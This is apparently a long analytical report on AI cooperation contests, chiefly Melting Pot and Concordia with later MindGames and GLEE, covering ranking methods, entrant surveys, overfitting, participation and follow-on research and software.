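The choice of ranking method could have decided the contest. If the organisers had selected the top five by ranked pairs or by separate runs, cgcal would have missed the final. The loss-aversion agent, which finished third overall, would have missed it under maximal lotteries. Even by Elo, it qualified by only four points over the sixth-placed entry, equivalent to winning 50.6% of comparisons. The number of entries above the baseline varies less, from 13 to 15 across the five methods.

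Smith and colleagues write in the contest paper that cgcal was never in the top five during the evaluation, but it is in the top five under three of the five methods in their tables. They also present a combined Elo ranking for both phases as confirmation of the final result. That ranking has the same top three entries, but it is weak confirmation because it includes the cross-play results it is supposed to confirm. The agreement among the voting methods in cross-play is better evidence that cgcal was the best of the finalists, but it does not show that cgcal was the best of all 25 entries, since 20 of them never played in the final.

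### What the entrants reported

Twenty teams answered a survey after the contest. Smith and colleagues compared the entrants' ratings of their own skills with their final ranks. Because first place is rank 1, a negative correlation means that teams that rated themselves higher on a skill tended to finish higher. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for each correlation, assuming all 20 teams answered the question.

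| Skill | Correlation with final rank | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Working with open-source code | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Programming | −0.81 | −0.92 to −0.57 |
| Academic research | −0.32 | −0.67 to 0.14 |
| Machine learning | −0.10 | −0.52 to 0.36 |
| Game theory | +0.20 | −0.27 to 0.59 |
| Working with language models | +0.48 | 0.05 to 0.76 |

Final rank was therefore closely related to programming skills but hardly related to knowledge of machine learning or game theory. Teams with more experience of language models tended to finish lower. The weaker correlations are uncertain because they rest on only 20 answers. The ranges for machine learning and game theory are compatible with a moderate advantage, a moderate disadvantage or no effect.

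The correlation of −0.95 is very strong for a self-assessment, as it would mean that answers to one question about open-source code accounted for about 90% of the variation in rank. Smith and colleagues do not state how many answers each correlation is based on, and a very small number could easily produce one this strong. Entrants also rated themselves after the contest, so those who knew they had done well may have felt more confident of their skills. The correlations therefore cannot show that better programming caused the better results.

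Still, programming skill may well have mattered a great deal, because entrants had trouble with the unfinished software. People used to working with other people's code would have lost less time to these problems. A team that understood cooperation well but struggled with the software would have had few chances to test its ideas. If so, the ranking partly reflected the ability to work with unfinished software, which is close to what a sceptic would call benchmark engineering.

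Teams that tried other core ideas before settling on one also did better, with an average rank of 10.4 compared with 22.0 for those that did not. The second group must have been small, because no more than seven of 25 teams can have an average rank of 22. The teams that tried other ideas may have ranked higher simply because they spent more time on the contest. Teams that spent 11–50% of their time debugging did better than those that spent 10% or less, or more than 75%.

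The teams developed their agents mostly by trial and error. All 20 studied logs or replays of their agents' behaviour, 18 tested ideas in small experiments, 16 used submissions to the contest website to find problems, and 15 consulted the research literature. Some read the logs closely to learn how agents negotiated, and some built their own benchmarks.

Teams also learned from one another through the public leaderboard. They watched which agents did well, tried to guess their strategies from their names, and changed their own designs in response. A few teams chose obscure names to make this harder. Rankings shifted so much that several teams aimed for consistent results instead of an occasional high score. Entrants also complained that the ratings sometimes didn't match their own idea of cooperation.

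### How far the results can be trusted

Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher in the development phase than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues accept that the low final scores may therefore reflect overfitting to the development scenarios rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. Teams had two months of daily feedback to adapt their agents to those scenarios. In Melting Pot, by contrast, eight teams beat the best baseline on both the public and the final scenarios.

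But the drop could also come from a change in partners. The final test included uncooperative partners, which the development phase did not, and an agent usually has less to gain from them. A fall in score would therefore be normal even without overfitting. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing scores on new scenarios with cooperative partners and new scenarios with uncooperative ones.

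Gemma 2 also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and in those cases a low score is hardly evidence about cooperation. Because of the cost, Smith and colleagues reported results only for Gemma 2. The 14 scenarios covered only a few social situations, all in text, without gestures or facial expressions.

The mean of 0.426 is therefore best read as a result for these scaffolds, this model and these scenarios. The comparison with the baseline is more robust because every agent used the same model and took the same test. It supports the narrower conclusion that a few scaffolds helped Gemma 2 earn more in these scenarios, while most did not clearly help.

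### Tests with newer models

No full rerun of the contest with models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the scores still reflect what one 2024 model could do. Newer models would probably make fewer of the basic mistakes that troubled entrants, such as losing track of the task, but it is less certain that they would cooperate better.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in groups of ten agents, all running the same model, on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping others. Over 20 rounds, OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved only 17%. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance (0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but the gap between o3-mini and o3 shows that a more capable model can do much worse even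 when agents lose nothing by cooperating.

Simpler tests have been easier to repeat. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reran an earlier experiment on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with four newer models from three companies. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The procedure was unchanged, so these results are directly comparable with the earlier ones. The Concordia contest still lacks such a comparison, although Smith and colleagues released the entrants' code and preserved the software version they used.

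Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a rerun in *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*. They used Pub Coordination and Haggling from the contest with four newer models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Kimi-K2.6. But they reduced each situation to a single choice from a fixed list and calculated the payoffs with a formula. There was no open-ended conversation and no Game Master to interpret what the agents did.

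Their method, HARP+, keeps a numerical estimate of each agent's hidden preferences outside the language model. It starts with a list of possible preferences and a probability for each. When decisions repeat, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to preferences that would make the observed behaviour likely. A central planner then chooses actions for all the agents it controls. In Pub Coordination, HARP+ came within 1% of a planner that knew everyone's preferences, while the best methods that left these judgements to a language model fell short by 5–30%. In Haggling, HARP+ did at least as well as every other method without inside knowledge in all nine versions of the game.

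These results are not comparable with the contest scores, because a Concordia entrant's agents each had to act on their own, and the advantage of a central planner can be large. In another test by Shi and colleagues, five players chose between pubs, and the researchers controlled two of the players. Over five rounds, methods with central coordination fell 0.6 to 0.75 points short of the best possible result. When each agent chose for itself, the shortfall was 1.9 to 2.0 points, even with the same language model.

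The simplified version of Haggling has the same weakness as the contest's scoring rule. Shi and colleagues measured the payoff of the players the planner controlled, not everyone's total. When they had the planner maximise that payoff instead of joint welfare, the participant who gained least could end up with even less.

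## Who took part and what they worked on afterwards

Trivedi and colleagues report that "over 600 participants", meaning individual people, took part in Melting Pot. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives a similar number, 672, for submissions. These came from 117 teams, each of which could submit two entries a day.

| | Melting Pot (2023) | Concordia (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 600 | 197 |
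| Teams | 117 | Not reported |
| Submissions | 672 | 878 attempts |
| Teams with an agent in the development phase | 73 | Not reported |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |

The 600 people probably include some who signed up and never submitted anything. If all of them had been active members of the 117 teams, the average team would have had more than five people, and AIcrowd at first allowed no more than five, although it later raised the limit to ten. The gap between 117 teams and 73 is unexplained, but it may be due to teams whose code failed to run.

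Another 50 teams left between the development phase and the final. Staying would have taken almost no effort, because a team could enter the final by naming an agent it had already submitted. Only eight of the 73 teams had beaten the best published baseline by then, so many of the others may have thought they had no chance of a prize.

Signing up takes a few minutes, so the number of final teams is a better measure of sustained work than the number of participants. By that measure the two contests were about the same size, although Melting Pot had three times as many participants. Concordia's participants averaged 4.5 submission attempts each, and Melting Pot's about 1.1 submissions. Either Concordia's participants tried harder or its count included fewer people who signed up and did nothing.

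### How the organisers recruited entrants

For Melting Pot, AIcrowd accepted applications for computing credits only from a list of eligible countries, and stopped taking them about three weeks after the contest opened. The amount on offer is unclear, because AIcrowd's *challenge rules* list a total of $20,000 for credits and travel grants, while the contest page lists up to $60,000.

The Melting Pot organisers also reduced the computation needed to learn the games. The original software shows an agent an image of 88 × 88 pixels with three colour values each, or 23,232 numbers at every step. The starter code shrank each 8 × 8-pixel square of the game world to a single pixel, which left 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 numbers, 64 times fewer. Trivedi and colleagues found no significant loss of performance and credit the change with attracting academic labs and independent researchers, though the winning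 team did no training. They could not check whether the change attracted entrants, because every entrant received the same code.

Entrants could get help from forums, tutorials and office hours, and could look for teammates on AIcrowd. But a contest also gives teams reasons to keep their ideas to themselves. Partway through the Melting Pot contest, the organisers stopped showing sample videos on the leaderboard so that teams would not reveal their agents' behaviour to rivals. Prize winners had to publish their code under an open-source licence, but other entrants could learn from it only after the contest ended.

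The Concordia organisers did more to bring people together beforehand. The hackathon with Apart Research, on 6–8 September 2024, had its own prize pool of $2,000, and CBMM advertised it as a chance to practise customising agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, members of some teams met there and others met in the contest's Slack group. These teams are the clearest examples of working relationships that might not have formed without the contest, although the foundation does not say how many there were.

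Nine entrants became authors of the Melting Pot paper, as the organisers had promised top performers. The title page of the Concordia paper lists 68 entrants, about a third of everyone who took part, under the heading "Participants with Notable Contributions". They include lower-ranked entrants, such as several people from the Communication University of China, whose entry, judging by its name, came 22nd.

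Sharing credit this widely makes sense if the goal is to build a community. Beining Zhang, an entrant from the University of Southampton, presents the contest on a personal website as a research project on how language agents behave "under cooperation pressure" and links to the co-authored paper. The page does not mention any later work on cooperation.

### Most finishing teams were short of computing power

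Concordia entrants had to run a language model many times to test an agent in long conversations, though they did not have to train one. Smith and colleagues report that 14 of the 20 teams that answered the survey after the contest felt held back by a lack of computing power, while the other six had enough. The shortage limited how much those 14 could test, which models they could try and whether they could build their own leaderboard. Some ran into Google Cloud's limits on the use of graphics processors.

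Five of the 25 final teams did not answer, so the share of final teams short of computing power was between 56% and 76%. The problem was common even among teams that finished, and it may have been worse among those that gave up, which the survey did not cover.

Smith and colleagues do not report which teams got the $33,000 in computing support or whether those teams were among the 14, so it is hard to tell whether the support was too small or went to the wrong teams. The 5 October application deadline may have been too early for some, since a team a few weeks into the work might not have known how much testing it would need.

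### Where the Concordia entrants worked

Smith and colleagues list affiliations for 70 of the 197 entrants. The table below groups those 70 by the location of their institution, which may differ from their nationality.

| Location | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| China, including Hong Kong | 13 | Communication University of China (6), Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (3), others (4) |
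| United Kingdom | 9 | University College London (4), King's College London (3), Southampton (2) |
| Colombia | 7 | Universidad de los Andes (4), Bancolombia (3) |
| Canada | 6 | University of Toronto and Vector Institute (6) |
| United States | 5 | Carnegie Mellon (2), others (3) |
| Russia | 3 | ITMO University (2), Innopolis University (1) |
| India and Nepal | 2 | IIT Roorkee (1), Pulchowk Campus (1) |
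| No country given or obvious | 3 | Apart Research (2), Companoid Labs and Herbert Computer (1) |
| Listed as "Independent" | 22 | |

Of the 48 people with a named institution, 41 were at universities or research institutes. Four worked only for companies, two were at the non-profit Apart Research, and one listed both a company and a university. The contest reached beyond the American and British institutions that ran it, with more of the listed entrants working in Colombia than in the United States.

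But these numbers are small, so a single large team can change them a lot. Colombia ranks third because of what appears to be one team, whose entry named both the bank Bancolombia and the Universidad de los Andes. The six people from the Communication University of China also seem to have worked together. So the table is better evidence that a few groups in a country took part than that the contest was popular there. It also leaves out 127 participants, who were probably less active and may have had different backgrounds.

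The "Independent" category is the largest and the least reliable. It includes Taehun Cha, who won the contest, although the foundation's list of winners describes Cha as a doctoral candidate at Korea University. It also includes Peter Stone, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who pioneered research on teamwork between agents that have never interacted before. Smith and colleagues cite earlier multi-agent research by Jiaxun Cui and Fangwei Zhong, two names that also appear in the category. Zhong co-wrote a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2022.

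Smith and colleagues compiled the affiliations partly from the survey, so some people may be listed as "Independent" only because they left the question blank. The label is sometimes right, since the foundation also describes Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel, who came second, and both members of the super_agent team as independent.

The error matters because field-building is partly meant to reach outsiders. The list shows 31% of these entrants as having no institutional affiliation, but the true proportion is lower, and some of the supposed outsiders had been working on multi-agent problems for years.

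The Melting Pot organisers published no similar list. Trivedi and colleagues write that their participants included independent researchers and people in industry and academic labs, and that some had a strong background in the area and others were new to it. They give no numbers, so readers cannot tell how many were new.

### Who came back for the second contest

None of the nine entrants who co-wrote the Melting Pot paper is among the 70 named Concordia entrants, but all nine Melting Pot organisers returned to help with Concordia, eight as organisers and one as an adviser.

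The lack of overlap does not show that the Melting Pot entrants lost interest in cooperation, since Concordia used language-model agents and required different skills. Some of the nine may also have been among the 127 unnamed participants, and nine people are a tiny sample of more than 600. Still, if the first contest had created a stable community that moved from one challenge to the next, some overlap among its most successful members would be likely.

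Three of the nine (Haoyuan Qin, Mian Deng and Ziwei Deng) went on to describe the methods of their runner-up entry, rookie, in a 2024 paper on mixed-motive collaboration. That is more than many contestants do, but a paper about a contest entry doesn't show that they joined the field. Work on a new question about cooperation, without a prize or a deadline, would be evidence that they had.

The eight people in Concordia's five finalist teams are also hard to follow from the contest records, which list their affiliations around the time of the event but not their later research. Cha was a doctoral student, Hyeonggeun Yun worked for two companies, three members were independent, and the three who built MegaMind had ties to a company and several Russian institutions. A lack of later papers would prove little for someone in a company, who could use what they learned in the contest without publishing.

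The best-documented later work on cooperation comes from two Concordia entrants who did not reach the final, Emanuel Tewolde and Elizaveta Tennant. Both have published on how to make AI agents cooperate.

### Emanuel Tewolde and CoopEval

Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, shares first authorship of *CoopEval* with Xiao Zhang. The paper cites both contests and appeared in 2026 at ICML, another large machine learning conference. Tewolde and Zhang kept the agents the same and changed the rules for their interactions, whereas Concordia's organisers fixed the situations and asked entrants to design better agents.

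A developer can prompt or train an agent to be more considerate, but this helps only if its users and providers want a considerate agent. Someone who runs an online marketplace, for example, has little control over the agents that visit it. The researchers therefore looked for rules that make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. They tested four kinds: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting players hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts.

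In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The players could agree to a contract that requires anyone who defects on a cooperator to give that player 2 points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Defect** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

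Cooperating now earns 2 points whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1. Selfish players will therefore cooperate, and because nobody defects, they never have to make the payment.

A mediator can achieve something similar without any payments. It could announce that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too, but only 1 by staying out and defecting, because the mediator then also defects.

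In theory, all four kinds of rule can support cooperation between rational players. The experiments tested whether language models would use these rules to cooperate. Six models played one another and made more than 50,000 decisions. Tewolde reports the results on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Average score in four social dilemmas |
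|---|---|
| None, one-off game | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with a long chain of past interactions | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own recent record | 0.321 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 |
| Mediator | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.801 |

Without any special rule, the models nearly always defected. More information about reputations made things worse, perhaps because the models had trouble interpreting a long history. Contracts and mediators are easier to understand because the consequences of each choice are stated in advance.

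The researchers then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. With no special rule, the score fell to 0.021 as GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out. With contracts, mediators or repetition, the score rose above 0.99. Whether competition between models favoured cooperation or defection in these games depended on the rules.

Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies only to these versions of the rules. The games are also much simpler than Concordia's, with a few fixed actions and no characters, such as village elders, to persuade. But the study addresses a general question about cooperation and does not depend on the contest's software or scoring. It would be an excellent result for the contest if the contest had drawn its author into the field.

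However, Tewolde already belonged to this circle. By 2023 Tewolde had published with Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld on games in which a player forgets earlier decisions. Conitzer was an adviser to the Melting Pot contest and leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, which the foundation supported with a $500,000 grant from 2021. Tewolde appears as "Independent" in the list of Concordia entrants, so anyone relying on that list would have taken Tewolde for an outsider.

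The contest could still have influenced what Tewolde studied. The 2023 work was mathematical theory, while *CoopEval*, which came after Concordia, is an experiment with language models. But language models were attracting researchers from many fields in those years. Tewolde also holds a doctoral fellowship in cooperative AI, which is a more direct reason to keep working on the subject than a contest two years earlier.

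The contest may also have helped people find collaborators. Tewolde thanks Akash Kundu for co-leading one of the first two studies in this line of research, and an Akash Kundu from Apart Research is among the Concordia entrants. Since Zhang co-led *CoopEval*, Kundu presumably co-led the other study, which tested whether agents cooperate more with agents they believe to be similar to themselves. They generally did, but whether the similarity score was meaningful or random made little difference. Tewolde does not say how the two met. Kundu was probably already familiar with the subject, since Apart Research had co-hosted the hackathon.

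### Elizaveta Tennant and prior interest

Tennant entered Concordia from University College London. Tennant's later work follows from earlier work even more clearly than Tewolde's does. In 2023, a year before the contest, Tennant published a study with Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi of how reinforcement learning agents behave in social dilemmas when rewarded for acting morally. A 2025 paper by Tennant and colleagues, which *CoopEval* cites, applies a similar idea to language models by fine-tuning them towards moral decisions.

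Tennant's later research continued a programme that had begun before Concordia. Tennant tries to change what an agent values, while Tewolde, the other entrant, addresses the same problem by changing the rules so that the agent's values matter less. *CoopEval* objects that developers may not use methods like Tennant's, or that competition may gradually weaken their effects. This objection has some force in an open marketplace, but less where one company controls all the agents. Tewolde acknowledges that changing the rules could also make collusion easier.

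Later work is hard to trace by name. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a finding by "Tennant et al., 2026" that four leading models changed up to 22% of their moral judgments when the same considerations came in a different order. The subject fits, but a surname is not enough to identify the author. Shi, Wang and colleagues, who tested their planning method on two Concordia games in 2026, share surnames with two entrants from King's College London, but both surnames are very common. If they are the same people, they were still using the contest's games at least a year after it ended.

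### Why later papers cannot show recruitment

A contest can recruit people who would not otherwise have worked on the subject, and it can retain people who would otherwise have left. Later papers by entrants are consistent with either effect, but also with a contest that attracted people who were already interested and would have carried on anyway. Tewolde and Tennant were both interested in the subject before the contest, so their papers are poor evidence of recruitment.

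Suppose that 20 of the 70 named entrants published research on cooperation within two years of the contest, and that 14 of those 20 had also done so before it. (The 20 and the 14 are invented.) Anyone judging the contest by later papers would credit it with recruiting 20 researchers, but it could have recruited at most six. Some of those six might have come to the subject anyway, since research on language-model agents was growing quickly. Some of the other 14 might have stayed in the field because of the contest, but their publication records wouldn't show whether that was the reason.

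Tewolde and Tennant are also not representative. Established researchers are easier to trace because they publish under their own names and cite one another. A newcomer who took a company job in multi-agent safety after Concordia might leave no public record. The easiest examples to find therefore tend to understate how many newcomers the contests brought into the field and exaggerate the role of prior interest.

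A fair estimate would need a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. Applicants for computing credits would be a better source than participants who signed up and dropped out, who were probably less interested from the start. Because the foundation had to choose among the applicants, it could follow up a few years later with those who narrowly received credits and those who narrowly missed them, and compare what they were working on. This would measure the effect of the credits, not of the contest as a whole.

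Even then, the groups would be small. If 12 of 30 supported applicants were still studying cooperation two years later, compared with six of 30 who had been turned down, the supported group's rate would be twice as high, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The organisers could have learned more by asking on the sign-up form whether entrants had worked on cooperation or multi-agent systems before. They could then have distinguished newcomers from people like Tewolde and Tennant at the start, and known which newcomers to contact later.

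## The papers, software and later contests that followed

Each contest also produced a NeurIPS paper, a public set of test scenarios and code for at least some entrants' agents, all of which people who never entered can use.

| | Melting Pot | Concordia |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Final test scenarios | Public since June 2024 | Public in version 1.8.9 of the software (November 2024) |
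| Entrants' agents | Winner's code online | Zip file of individual agents |
| Results | Scores public since July 2024 | Rankings in the paper, no data set |
| Ability labels for scenarios | Yes | Yes |

### What the organisers released

Trivedi and colleagues promised to publish all 51 held-out scenarios, and Google DeepMind added the contest's scenarios and bots to the Melting Pot software in June 2024. The bots may be the most useful part of the release, since researchers would otherwise have to design, train and check their own. But anyone can now train against these bots, so the scenarios no longer work as a hidden test, and another contest would need new scenarios.

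In the release notes, Google DeepMind acknowledged that two of the contest's scenarios were set up wrongly. One *Clean Up* scenario used a "nice" version of the intended bot, and one *Territory: Rooms* scenario was an exact copy of another, so the final had 50 different scenarios, not 51. If about a quarter of the 51 scenarios (13) were in *Territory: Rooms*, the repeated scenario made up about 4% of the final score instead of 2%. That difference is probably too small to have changed the order of the leading teams.

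Google DeepMind corrected the bot and deleted the copy in December 2024, in version 2.4.0. That version is a better test, but a researcher who wants to compare a new agent with the 2023 entries should use version 2.3.1, which still has both mistakes.

For Concordia, Smith and colleagues published the scenarios, labels, evaluation scripts and agents, but no data. To find out how often the agents broke their promises, for example, a researcher would have to run them again with Gemma 2, and the new conversations could differ from those in the contest.

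### Who has used the material

Melting Pot dates from 2021 and Concordia from 2023, both before their contests, and many papers that use them are unrelated to the contests. For Melting Pot, the scenario numbers help to identify these papers. The public *Clean Up* scenarios are numbered 0 to 8, and higher numbers, such as the faulty scenario 20, come from the contest. A study that tests agents only on the first nine uses the older suite.

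The clearest later use of Melting Pot contest material is the 2025 re-analysis of the entrants' scores, which some of the organisers co-wrote. The clearest use of Concordia material is the 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, which turned two of the contest's five situations into simpler games. *CoopEval*, a benchmark, cites both contests but uses its own games. None of these three studies ran the entrants' agents, although the people the contests were meant to attract had put the most work into them.

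The Concordia library is also used outside the contest. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) describes a web application for running Concordia simulations without writing code. The application makes the library available to more people, but it does not use the contest's scenarios or agents.

### What changed in Concordia 2.0

The contest's influence on the Concordia library is easiest to see in the versions from late 2024. According to the release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), the developers added the division into substrates and scenarios shortly before the contest, along with scripts for testing entrants' agents and calculating Elo ratings. In September they added a tool for limiting an agent's calls to the language model.

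The notes also explain some of the entrants' complaints about unstable software. The developers released at least nine versions during the two-month development phase. State Formation, one of the five substrates, first appears in the notes on 19 October, more than a month after the phase began. On 13 November, two days before the phase ended, the developers fixed a bug that had kept some players from seeing the outcomes of certain steps.

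Version 2.0 followed in July 2025 and reorganised the library. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes its design, which borrows the "entity-component" pattern from video games. An entity is a named container for components, each of which does one job. An agent playing the fruit seller Maeve might have one component for her memories and another for her goals. On Maeve's turn, each of these components supplies text, and a single "acting" component uses that text to choose what she does. A developer can replace the memory component without rewriting the rest of the agent.

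In version 2.0, the Game Master is also an entity, so a developer can give it components suited to a strict test or to an open-ended story. The developers also added two "engines" that control the order of play. One makes players act in turn, and the other makes them act at the same time, as the Prisoner's Dilemma requires. Simulations no longer need a clock. They can also save their state after each turn, so a researcher can resume a long run or replay it from a chosen point.

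Some of these changes would make another contest easier to run, but the developers do not credit any of them to the contest in their notes. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in March 2025 that the entries had offered "valuable insights" into what the software could do, but did not link these insights to particular changes. Teams wrote their agents for the structure used before the redesign, so anyone reusing the agents would probably have to modify them to run in version 2.0. Google DeepMind (2026) was still updating the library in March 2026, so the gap between the current software and the contest version is likely to grow.

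### MindGames

The MindGames contest at NeurIPS 2025 also tested language-model agents in social situations. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026) report in *MINDGAMES* that 76 teams submitted 944 agents, about 12 per team. A similar number of teams, 73, had an agent in Melting Pot's development phase.

The organisers chose four games to test theory of mind, or reasoning about others' beliefs and aims.

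| Game | Players | What players do | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Secretly divide troops among three battlefields | 8.5% |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | Talk, then cooperate with or defect on each of the others | 0% |
| Codenames | 4 | Guess a team's words from a partner's one-word clues | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Find the hidden mafia members, or avoid being found | 50.3% |

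Of the games in MindGames, only the Prisoner's Dilemma is clearly mixed-motive. Colonel Blotto is purely competitive, and in Codenames players cooperate with a teammate to beat another pair. The contest therefore overlaps with cooperative AI, but most of it is about outwitting opponents.

Agents played on an online server that matched them with other teams' agents. In the first stage, teams could watch their results and submit improved versions. The organisers then reset the ratings, and the final submissions played one another without further changes. The contest had separate divisions for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and for models of any size.

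The arena rated agents with TrueSkill, which, unlike basic Elo, also handles games with more than two players. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each agent's skill, initially 25, and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. Surprising results change the estimate most, as in Elo, and the uncertainty falls as the agent plays more games.

### Who won, and how

A team called In2AI won both divisions of the track that combined Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames. It entered the same 8-billion-parameter model in both and finished ahead of prompted agents that used the much larger GPT-5. It had trained the model on the games by reinforcement learning. A move's reward depended on what followed it, so a Codenames clue earned credit for the guesses it led to. The team left out moves whose effect it couldn't observe, such as a valid clue followed by an unreadable reply from the partner.

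In2AI's three members, Aliaksei Korshuk, Alexander Buyantuev and Ilya Makarov, had also built MegaMind, which led Concordia's evaluation phase and then came last by Elo among the finalists. They are the clearest case of Concordia entrants going on to a related contest. Their entry in MindGames shows a lasting interest in games between agents, though not necessarily in cooperation, since MindGames rewarded winning. It also fits the sceptic's prediction that contestants will simply move on to the next contest.

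Training made the biggest difference for small models. Four of the six leading entries in the small-model division were trained on game records, compared with one of six in the open division. Adding scaffolding to a small model sometimes made it worse. One team's Secret Mafia agent won 25% of its games, but only 16.7% after the team added a component for memory and deduction. When the team kept that design and trained the model on examples from a stronger one, the agent won 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that untrained models write unreliable summaries and then make mistakes by relying on them.

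This may help explain why most Concordia entries did not clearly beat the baseline, since teams could add scaffolding to Gemma 2 but could not submit a retrained model. However, the evidence comes from a few teams' own tests in a different game. Scaffolding also worked well without training for the runner-up among small models in the three-game track, whose model wrote code to work out the state of the game and check that a move was legal.

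### Winning because others fail

In Secret Mafia, agents often did best by avoiding mistakes while others made them. The top-ranked small-model agent made an error in only 4 of its 130 final-stage games, while its opponents made errors in 129. An opponent's error ended 61 of those games. Games that ended early averaged fewer than three turns instead of the usual 8–12, which left little time for deception or detective work. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking mostly shows which agents survived other agents' errors.

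Codenames had a milder version of the problem, because an illegal clue ended the game at once. Opponents' illegal clues ended 34 of In2AI's 69 games. The organisers recommend reporting such games separately. They also suggest that rankings in other arenas probably do not measure strategy if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

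In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the software replaced every unreadable choice with "cooperate". This kept games going and made the results look much cleaner, with no errors in 1,012 final-stage games, but an agent that could not follow the format would also look generous. Anyone who uses the records to study cooperation should separate deliberate choices from these replacements.

The organisers made this kind of check possible by publishing 29,571 games with the players' messages and moves. They also kept seven leading small-model entries as a reference set, so researchers can test a new agent offline in 198 games. This gives other researchers much more to work with than Concordia's organisers left, including the conversations.

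### A Prisoner's Dilemma that ignores joint gains

MindGames added up each player's points over a whole game of the Prisoner's Dilemma, then gave +1 to the player or players with the most points and −1 to the rest. The table shows the effect of this rule in a single round among players A, B and C. It uses the payoffs from the start of the report, where two cooperators earn 1 each and a lone defector earns 1.5 while the other player loses 0.5.

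| What the players do | Points (A, B, C) | Total | Contest reward (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | +1, +1, +1 |
| A defects on B and C, who cooperate with everyone | 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | +1, −1, −1 |
| B and C cooperate only with each other, and A defects on both | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | −1, +1, +1 |
| All defect | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +1, +1, +1 |

Three cooperators and three defectors get the same reward, although the cooperators earn 6 points in total and the defectors earn nothing. The third row shows that cooperation can still help an agent win, but here two players cooperate against a third. In Melting Pot, too, entrants could gain by cooperating with some players at others' expense.

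The arena's ratings also favour agents that finish above their opponents. If three equally rated agents tie, none gains on the others, which gives each a reason to defect near the end, when the others have no time to retaliate. Wang and colleagues report that one leading team's trained agents all ended up always defecting.

### Live opponents and hidden tests

Both methods are meant to stop entrants from preparing for particular opponents. In Melting Pot, the organisers kept some bots hidden. In a live arena, entrants face other teams' agents, which keep changing as those teams improve them.

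This makes overfitting harder, but it still happened in MindGames. Wang and colleagues found that many trained agents seemed to exploit the opponents they had met in training instead of learning to model opponents in general. The opponents in a live arena also depend on who enters. If nearly every team submits a defector, the arena cannot test how an agent treats a cooperator, whereas Melting Pot's designers could ensure that it met altruists, free riders and reciprocators. Live ratings are also hard to compare between years because the opponents change. The MindGames reference set solves that problem by providing a fixed test, but future teams can overfit to it.

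Concordia combined the two methods, using hidden partners to select the finalists and then having the finalists play one another. The winner changed between the stages, which suggests that the second stage measured something different. Whether a score rewards joint gains depends on how the organisers turn the results into a ranking, not on whether the opponents are live or hidden.

In his essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation about spite in tournaments, Caspar Oesterheld proposes a way to remove the incentive for spite. The organisers randomly divide entrants into groups A and B. Agents in group A play only those in group B, and each group has its own ranking. An agent then gains nothing by harming its opponents, because it is not competing with them for a place.

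The main drawback is less information, because with 40 entrants each agent would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. Oesterheld also worries that outsiders could combine the two rankings and restore the incentive for spite. Organisers could prevent this by publishing only the order of the agents, but readers then could not tell a close second from a distant one.

A three-player game like the MindGames Prisoner's Dilemma would need three groups, with one player from each in every game, because with only two groups at least two players would always come from the same one. The organisers would also have to rank agents by points instead of wins. Three cooperators would then score 2 each, and three defectors would score nothing. Exploiting a cooperator would still earn an agent more points in a single round, but over repeated rounds the others could respond, and the agent would have no further reason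 to lower the others' scores.

### GLEE

The GLEE (Games in Language-based Economic Environments) contest tested agents against people as well as other teams' agents. In their call for entries, *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026*, the organisers invited researchers, students and developers to build agents for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The contest ran online from 1 to 29 August 2026, with $6,000 in prizes. Entrants could also play the games themselves through a website or submit a four-page paper for a NeurIPS workshop.

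GLEE's human players are a useful addition, because cooperative AI is supposed to help people as well as machines, and neither Melting Pot nor Concordia tested agents with people. GLEE is closest in subject to Concordia's Haggling, and scoring agents on their own profit would again reward hard bargaining at the other side's expense. With human players, a person would bear that loss. A fairer test of cooperation would also count what the other side gained and whether the agent misled them.

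### Who ran the later contests

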